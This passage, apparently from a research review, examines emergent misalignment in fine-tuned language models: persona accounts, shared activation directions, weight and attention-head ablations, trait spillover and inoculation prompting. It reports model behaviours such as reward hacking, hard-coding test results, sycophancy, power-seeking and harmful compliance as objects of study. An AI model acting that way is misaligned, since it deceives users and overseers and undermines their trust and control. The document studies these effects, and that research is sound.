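If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, it should resemble a model told to be evil. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating their distance analysis on the full set of 2,000 prompts. The table shows the correlation between how far a prompt is from the insecure-code training data and how harmful the answer is.

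| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| **Average** | **−0.75** | **−0.08** | **+0.43** |

Li and colleagues conclude that EM is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The averages support this, but the evil prompt's average of −0.08 is mostly the result of Olmo and Gemma cancelling each other out. In Olmo, harmfulness fell with distance as consistently under the evil prompt as after fine-tuning.

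The result is also evidence against only a simple version of the persona account. A system prompt tells the model to be evil in every conversation, while examples of insecure code show how the assistant behaves when writing code. A model could learn a malicious character and portray it more often in conversations that resemble programming. This would produce a gradient, but the account would then explain broad spread less well, because distance would still be needed to explain where the character appears. Hunter and colleagues found that a trait's side effects depend on the training method, which is a separate problem for the strong form of the account.

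### One direction or several?

In earlier work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that different harmful datasets lead models to the same internal representation of misalignment. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a direction in activation space by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Directions from different training sets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). Removing one model's direction from other models' activations also reduced their misalignment.

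The high similarities came from training sets with similar formats, so they are not strong evidence for a single disposition. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data.

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
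| Olmo | Risky financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same medical advice, rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes, rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Training on unpopular tastes, which are not harmful, produced a direction closer to that of bad medical advice than training on the medical advice in code form did. Format seems to matter at least as much as whether the training content expresses a bad value. Still, a similarity of 0.46 is substantial, since two random directions in a space with 5,000 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. The results therefore fit a partly shared direction better than a universal one or no sharing at all.

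The near-zero similarity for insecure code may also be partly due to how researchers obtain the directions. If some of the insecure-code model's "misaligned" answers were just code where it didn't belong, like the SQL replies in Hao and Andrews's experiments, the model's direction would partly represent writing code.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removal deletes the part of each activation $h$ that lies along the direction's unit vector $v$:

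$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model originally gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. That increase is hard to reconcile with a single direction causing misalignment in every model. However, the result comes from one model at one layer, and it would be useful to know how much removing a random direction changes the rate.

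Rao and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found only limited signs of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

### Shared weights

Other researchers have looked for sharing in the model's individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each weight $W$ by how much it contributed to a harmful answer:

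$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answer, and a strongly negative score means that deleting the weight should make the answer less likely. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. The deleted weights made up 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

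Deleting weights identified from malware requests also reduced the model's ability to produce hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so these abilities share some weights. Safety training may have caused this overlap, since the harmful weights were much easier to separate from the rest after developers trained the models to refuse such requests than before. Developers teach models to treat malware and hate speech alike, so the overlap may be more a result of refusal training than evidence about values in general.

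The experiment on emergent misalignment is more relevant. Orgad and colleagues identified weights from a model trained on one kind of harmful advice, deleted them from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on harmful advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but it showed substantially less misalignment on other subjects. In most cases the deletion also reduced this spread when the later fine-tuning used a different subject, whereas deleting random weights did not. So the spread depends partly on weights that matter across subjects.

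Deleting the weights behind ordinary harmful answers did not reduce EM, so complying with a harmful request and giving harmful answers to innocent questions seem to involve different mechanisms. This is another reason not to group them under one label.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, published in October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same attention heads, the components that move information between words, contribute to misalignment in different fine-tuned models. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the original towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effect for every copy.

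They then put the original outputs back into each fine-tuned model's top five heads. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had little effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models.

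These effects are large, but they come from nine test questions and one small model. All three datasets contain advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found similar directions. The same heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning of this model on advice, including advice written in capital letters. As a control, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice. This hardly changed that model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers, but it doesn't show whether a trained style would depend on the same heads.

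### Which results depend on the disputed tests?

Evidence from inside the model can counter the objection about measurement only if it doesn't rely on the same judges and questions. The studies differ a good deal in how much they rely on them.

| Result | Are a judge or broad test questions needed to find it? | Are they needed to measure its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| General solution fits better | Only to label the solutions general and narrow | No |
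| Toxic-persona feature becomes more active | No | Only for its effect on answers |
| Directions are similar | Yes | Only for the effect of removing them |
| Deleted weights reduce spread | Mostly not | Yes |
| Shared heads contribute to misalignment | Yes | Partly |

The comparison of general and narrow solutions depends least on a judge, because loss and resistance to noise are measured without one. Wang and colleagues chose their features with their misalignment test, but they also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most. The toxic feature also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%, so that rise can't come from counting too many kinds of answer as bad.

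Orgad and colleagues found their weights using answers on the training subject, but they needed a judge to show that misalignment had fallen. They counted only misaligned answers outside that subject, which reduced one problem. Haseeb and Tahir measured how much probability a model gave to a fixed misaligned answer compared with an aligned one, so they didn't have to score new answers. But the medical model had written both answers in every pair, and the pairs were selected partly by checking the answers for alignment, so the measure still depended on an earlier judgement.

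The more independent results make it unlikely that the spread of misalignment is only an artifact of broad tests. They don't establish that values spread further than styles, because the comparison models in these studies were trained on correct advice, secure code or other harmless content, not on a deliberate style. A model trained to write medical answers in capitals would probably also develop an internal change that affects every subject. It would be useful to measure how many untrained behaviours change with it, and whether training a broad style, such as a playful tone, changes as many as training on harmful advice does.

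## What difference remains when traits are compared under one test?

No published study appears to have trained values and styles under the same cue and then tested both at the same distances from the training data. Hunter and colleagues come closest to testing many traits the same way, but they measured spillover, the change in one trait caused by training another. They did not measure leakage from a cue, so their results don't show how far from its training data a trained trait still appears.

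### Twenty-four traits on one scale

Hunter and colleagues wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits. They increased one trait at a time in three models: the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before chat training), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Besides fine-tuning on 50 example answers, they tried system prompts, examples in the prompt, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They then scored each changed model on all 24 traits.

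If a model could also show narcissism when answering the power-seeking questions, training on narcissism would seem to spread to power-seeking. To prevent this, the group scored every reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions that separated high from low answers on more than one unintended trait. The filter makes the comparison fairer but risks the over-matching described earlier. If honest answers tend to be cooperative, the filter may remove the questions that show this link.

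The group measured the spillover from trait A to trait B as

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\text{average log-odds of B after training A} - \text{average log-odds of B before}}{\sigma_B}$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of B's log-odds scores across prompts, in the original model and all the versions changed by the same method. The divisor is the same whichever trait was trained, so we can safely compare what spitefulness and overconfidence each do to agreeableness. Comparing how far agreeableness and power-seeking move is less safe. A trait that responds to everything has a large $\sigma_B$, and dividing by it makes the trait look steadier than it is.

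In the 237 runs that successfully changed the trait they trained, the average effect on the other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the trained one (median ratio 0.27). A run that moved its trained trait by 2 units would typically move the others by about half a unit, up or down. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 within each method, model family and model size. Runs with a stronger effect on the trained trait also had more spillover (correlation 0.45), so a strongly trained value would probably change other traits more than a weakly trained style would, even if both had the same ratio.

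### Values and styles of reasoning

Most of the 24 traits are values or personality traits, but three are closer to styles. Certainty means stating and defending positions more confidently than the evidence supports. Expected-value reasoning means weighing outcomes by their probability and size instead of fixing on the worst case. Procedural fidelity means insisting on the established procedure even when an exception seems justified. Hunter and colleagues don't give an average spillover for each kind of trait, and the individual results they describe are mixed.

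Training models to be spiteful shifted their reasoning style far more than training a reasoning style shifted their spitefulness. We would expect this if values spread further, but the spiteful examples may have taught a reasoning style directly. A spiteful answer has to include some kind of reasoning, which probably isn't a calm weighing of probabilities, whereas a careful calculation about insurance need not include any spite. The researchers accept that their training answers never isolate a single trait.

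Certainty is the main counterexample. Training it lowered agreeableness by 2.2 units, averaged over the three models, while the largest spillover from a value trait in the group's written results is 1.2, from spitefulness to compliance with harmful requests. The group mentions the certainty result as a large effect that a forecast had missed, so it isn't typical. A judge might also consider a firmly defended position disagreeable in itself, in which case the two traits partly overlap by definition.

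The group's released data should be enough to calculate the average ratio of spillover to trained effect for each kind of trait, but three styles are too few for a precise comparison. If the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.10 across traits, the 95% interval for the average of three traits would be at least ±0.11, which is large compared with a typical ratio of 0.27.

Excluding failed runs could also bias that average. Ten of the 72 fine-tuning runs didn't raise the trait they targeted enough to count, so the group excluded them. All ten targeted agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals, honesty and humility, or neuroticism. Chat models may already score too highly on the kinder traits for training to add much. The average for values would leave these runs out, while the average for styles would include every run.

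Hunter and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to forecast the spillover under different theories, such as that fine-tuning teaches surface features like warmth, hedging and length, or that it shifts the assistant's persona. The forecasts correlated with the results at 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than leaving the approach open. Results from fine-tuning the other two models predicted the spillover much better, with a correlation of 0.71. Spillover is therefore fairly regular across models, but neither the style theory nor the persona theory predicts it well.

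### What changes whichever trait is trained

Some spillover has little to do with the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues predicted how training trait A would affect trait B by averaging how training each of the other traits affected B. This forecast uses no information about A, yet its rank correlation with the results was 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in rank order. They call this shared effect drift. In the chat version of Qwen, drift raised claims of sentience by 0.72 units and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99.

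As a control, the group trained three copies of each model on data not meant to teach any trait. In the chat version of Qwen, the three traits moved in the same directions as before, but by only 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34. Overall, the neutral data shifted this model's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The drift also had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base version. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo part of the character that developers gave the assistant.

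An earlier version of the experiment showed something similar in the activations. The group measured the average shift in activations between the original model and each of 24 fine-tuned models. Every pair of shifts had a positive similarity, and a shared axis accounted for about half of each shift's length. After the group removed this axis, traits expected to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs.

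Drift can make a style look like a source of misalignment. Suppose that training a model on reckless advice raises its compliance with harmful requests by 0.90 units, and that training it on a playful tone raises compliance by 0.60. If drift accounts for 0.56 of each increase, the advice itself adds 0.34 and the tone 0.04. Removing drift leaves the gap between the two effects at 0.30 units but raises their ratio from 1.5 to 8.5. Drift cancels out of the gap only if both traits are trained into the same model by the same method, which isn't the case when one paper tests a value in a model that drifts a lot and another tests a style in a model that hardly drifts.

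### Clusters within the values

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits to see which rise and fall together, treating the changed versions of each model like the people in a personality study. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance and appeared in all three models. One factor included narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another ran from agreeableness and care for the user at one end to punitiveness and spite at the other. The third consisted of honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

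The group analysed each model separately, so the clusters can't come from some models changing more easily than others. Such differences could still explain the single strong direction that Domingues and colleagues found among their eight misaligned behaviours. In the group's analysis, power-seeking and spite belong to different factors, and self-preservation doesn't fit any factor well, which suggests that "misalignment" combines several dispositions.

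However, Hunter and colleagues trained one trait at a time, which would tend to separate the traits, whereas Domingues and colleagues often used data that were bad in several ways. When Hunter's group analysed only the fine-tuning runs that increased a trait, the results supported one or two factors, but that left only 14 to 18 runs per model. The factor analysis also excluded certainty, expected-value reasoning and procedural fidelity, so we can't tell whether styles cluster the way values do.

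Training some values changed other traits much more than training other values did. Training spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43 units, but training power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training narcissism lowered honesty and humility by just 0.08. Across the fine-tuning runs, the effect of training trait A on trait B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of training B on A. An experiment that uses one trait to represent all values could therefore get a very different answer if it used another.

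### The contextual generalization factor

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to measuring leakage for several traits at once. Their contextual generalization factor, $k$, is the leakage ratio with a separate baseline for each prompt, so a value of 1 means training changes the trait equally with and without the prompt.

They estimated $k$ in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The model first wrote two sets of answers to ordinary instructions, one playful and brief, the other empathetic and playful. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model, each on one set, with a prompt that asked for only one of that set's two traits, such as "Write a playful response." They scored each copy, with and without the prompt, on brevity, confidence, empathy, enthusiasm, optimism, playfulness, pragmatism and skepticism. Two sets of answers,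 two prompts for each and eight traits gave 32 comparisons.

The factor was consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower where training had a large effect. Wichers and colleagues plot the 32 comparisons without estimating $k$ for each trait. Nothing in their account suggests that dispositions such as empathy need a different factor from styles such as brevity, but the experiment had little chance of finding a difference. It used only four combinations of answers and request, five of the eight traits were never deliberately trained, and none of the eight is harmful. The prompts with and without the request differed by a single word, so the model had very little to use as a cue.

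A factor near 1 may seem to conflict with the success of inoculation, since it means that nearly everything training adds will leak. Inoculation can still work because the prompt leaves training with less to add. If training brings a trait to a fixed level when the prompt is present, then

$$\text{rise without the prompt} = k \times (\text{level in the training answers} - \text{level the prompt already produces})$$

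We can use this formula to estimate how much a difference in prompt strength could have affected the results from Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Suppose that capitals and reckless advice both score 5 before training and 90 in the training answers, and that $k$ is 1 for both. A prompt asking for capitals produces a score of 85, while one asking for reckless advice produces 30 because the model partly refuses. After inoculated training, capitals rise by 5 points without the prompt and reckless advice by 60. Plain fine-tuning would have raised each by 85, so the share of that rise remaining after inoculation is 0.06 for capitals and 0.71 for reckless advice.

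The shares calculated earlier from the actual results were 0.05 for capitals and 0.76 for sports advice. This example uses invented numbers, so it shows only that a gap of that size can appear when the two traits have the same tendency to leak, not that prompt strength caused the actual gap. Testing that explanation would require knowing how strongly each inoculation prompt produced its trait before training.

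Wichers and colleagues found in four settings that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. When they trained a model on sycophantic answers to mathematics problems, prompts asking for praise made it praise users less but did not stop it from agreeing with their wrong answers. One sentence can fully describe writing in capitals, but it may describe only some sycophantic behaviours, and the others can still spread.

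### Prompts unrelated to the trait

Arbitrary prompts avoid this problem, as Saxena's tags did. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, used such prompts in seven experiments based on work by Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues. Some prompts stated a fact, such as that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. Others gave the model an irrelevant identity, such as a perfume designer in New York. If a trait was weaker without the prompt, the model had probably tied the trait to the prompt.

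The table gives Riché and Warncke's own ratings of how much these prompts suppressed the traits in tests that left the prompts out, where more suppression means less leakage.

| Training data | Trait measured | Where the prompt stood | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, answered with pairs of styles such as French and playful | The two styles | User's message | Strong |
| Mathematics answered in Spanish and capitals | The two styles | System prompt | None; both styles spread more |
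| Bad medical advice | EM | System prompt | Moderate |
| Insecure code | EM | System prompt | Moderate |
| Reward hacking | EM | System prompt | Moderate |
| Hostile replies from a Reddit debating forum | Toxicity | User's message | Moderate |

The seventh experiment, on programs that cheat their tests, produced no clear EM and so offers no comparison.

The most and least suppressed traits were both styles, with EM and toxicity in between. When the prompts were placed in the system prompt, Spanish and capitals leaked more than EM did, the opposite of what we would expect if trained values spread further than styles. This isn't strong evidence that styles spread further, because each result comes from one training run and the tests differ. Only one of the arbitrary prompts reduced EM in the medical experiment, and only one clearly did so in the insecure-code experiment, so the differences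 in leakage may simply reflect how well each prompt worked as a cue.

A reply beneath the post suggests another explanation: an arbitrary prompt may suppress side effects first, and EM is a side effect of learning something else, while Spanish and capitals appear in the training answers themselves. This fits the medical experiment, where the prompt that reduced EM left the bad advice intact. However, arbitrary prompts also suppressed French and playfulness, which were in the training answers too.

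Small changes to the test prompt also affected the results. In the experiment with pairs of styles, the researchers normally put the line "Give a response to the following message:" before each test question. The arbitrary prompts suppressed the styles partly or fully with this line, depending on the prompt and the style, and suppressed both styles completely without it. In the insecure-code and reward-hacking experiments, EM was lower when the researchers trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than when they used the second prompt throughout, although neither prompt is related to misalignment.

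More training data also strengthened the suppression in the experiment with pairs of styles, but had no clear effect on Spanish and capitals. If one group trains a value on 6,000 examples and another trains a style on 500, the difference in leakage could come from the amount of data.

Arbitrary prompts sometimes have little effect. Wichers and colleagues used unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" as controls, and these were much less effective against reward hacking, sycophancy and toxicity than inoculation prompts were. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the unwanted trait reduced EM more than placebo prompts did. A matched comparison of traits would need a cue of intermediate strength, because a cue that confines every trait completely, or none at all, can't reveal a difference between them.

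### The missing experiment

A direct test would cross kind with breadth, as in the earlier table of capitals, playful tone, risky product and recklessness, with many traits in each of the four groups. The training sets would use the same prompts and differ only in the answers. One model should write all the answers, because Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often move towards the general character of the model that wrote their training data. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the trained model's shifts correlated with Qwen3-8B's character at 0.90.

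The researchers would use the same arbitrary cue for every trait, then repeat the experiment with several other cues. Africa and Holmes tried four versions of their learned token on models trained to hard-code program results. Without the token, the rate of hard-coding ranged from 4.4 to 13.7% depending on the version, while repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed it by only 1.4 points. On sports and financial advice, changing the token had almost no effect. Repeating the experiment many times with one cue could therefore give a precise result that doesn't hold for other cues.

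The traits should also be equally strong when the cue is present. One way to match them is to stop each training run when the trait appears in, say, 80% of answers to prompts similar to the training data. The runs would then use different amounts of data, which can itself affect leakage, so a second analysis could keep the amount of training equal and adjust for strength afterwards. If the two analyses disagree, the difference between the traits depends on how they were matched.

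The researchers would test every trait on the same prompts, with equal numbers in each band of distance from the training data. The prompts would allow both the values and the styles to show in the responses, and each prompt would appear with and without the cue. For the broad traits, the researchers would list the behaviours before training, score each one separately and average the rates.

Some runs should use the same cue and prompts with neutral answers, to show how much fine-tuning alone changes models. *A balloon effect* (2026), which studies how hidden traits pass between models through generated text, based its noise threshold for fine-tuned models on eight models trained without the trait. That threshold was 2 to 16 times as high as the one for models that only received different system prompts. Even harmless fine-tuning makes models differ, and a single neutral run would give little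 idea of how much.

A regression on the answers given without the cue could then separate the effects of kind, breadth and distance:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \alpha + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 D + \beta_4 (V \times D) + \beta_5 (B \times D) + u$$

$p$ is the probability that a behaviour appears. $V$ is 1 for a value and 0 for a style, $B$ is 1 for a broad trait and 0 for a narrow one, and $D$ is the distance from the training data, starting at 0 in the nearest band. The term $u$ lets each trait differ from others of its type. Since all the traits are equally strong when the cue is present, $\beta_1$ measures whether values leak more than styles on the nearest prompts. A positive $\beta_4$ would mean that values fall off more slowly with distance than styles do, which is the claim about reach.

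Equal strength matters for $\beta_4$ too. If one trait starts at 90% and another at 60%, and the log-odds of both fall by 2, they end at about 55% and 17%. The second loses more percentage points (43 against 35), although both decline at the same rate on the regression's log-odds scale.

### Reading a gap that falls from 20 points to 5

The invented results below show how matching might change a comparison. Each row adds one correction to the row above it, and each rate is the share of answers that show the trait without the cue.

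| Comparison | Values | Styles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tests | 34% | 14% | 20 points |
| Count one behaviour at a time | 16% | 14% | 2 points |
| Test both at the same distances | 16% | 8% | 8 points |
| Make both equally strong with the cue | 13% | 8% | 5 points |

Testing the traits at the same distance from their training data widens the gap in this example, because the styles were previously tested only near their training data, where they appear most often. A researcher who corrected only for breadth would wrongly conclude that almost no gap remained. The corrections also affect one another, so the change at each step doesn't isolate the contribution of breadth, distance or strength.

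Three quarters of the original gap has gone when measured in percentage points, but only about half has gone in log-odds, because both final rates are low and 13% is still well above 8%. Whether matching removes "most" of the difference can therefore depend on the scale, so the researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

The number of traits tested limits what we can conclude from the remaining 5-point gap. Suppose traits of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 12 values and 12 styles, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 13, so the true difference could be zero or more than half of the original 20 points. With about 50 traits of each kind, the interval would narrow to roughly 1 to 9. Thousands more answers about the same 24 traits wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty is how other values and styles would behave.

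An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the two kinds are the same. To show that, the researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses this approach on a different question, with a margin of 3 percentage points. With the same margin here, a gap of 5 points would not count as equivalence, however precisely it was measured.

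Very different patterns could also produce an average gap of 5 points. The following two patterns both average 13% for values and 8% for styles.

| Distance | Pattern A: values | Pattern A: styles | Pattern B: values | Pattern B: styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 17% | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Middle | 13% | 6% | 12% | 7% |
| Far | 9% | 2% | 5% | 3% |

In pattern A, values and styles leak about equally near the training data, but styles then fade much faster with distance. The regression would give a clearly positive $\beta_4$, and values would reach further. In pattern B, the odds of seeing a value are about 1.75 times the odds of seeing a style at every distance. Both fade at the same rate, so $\beta_4$ would be close to zero.
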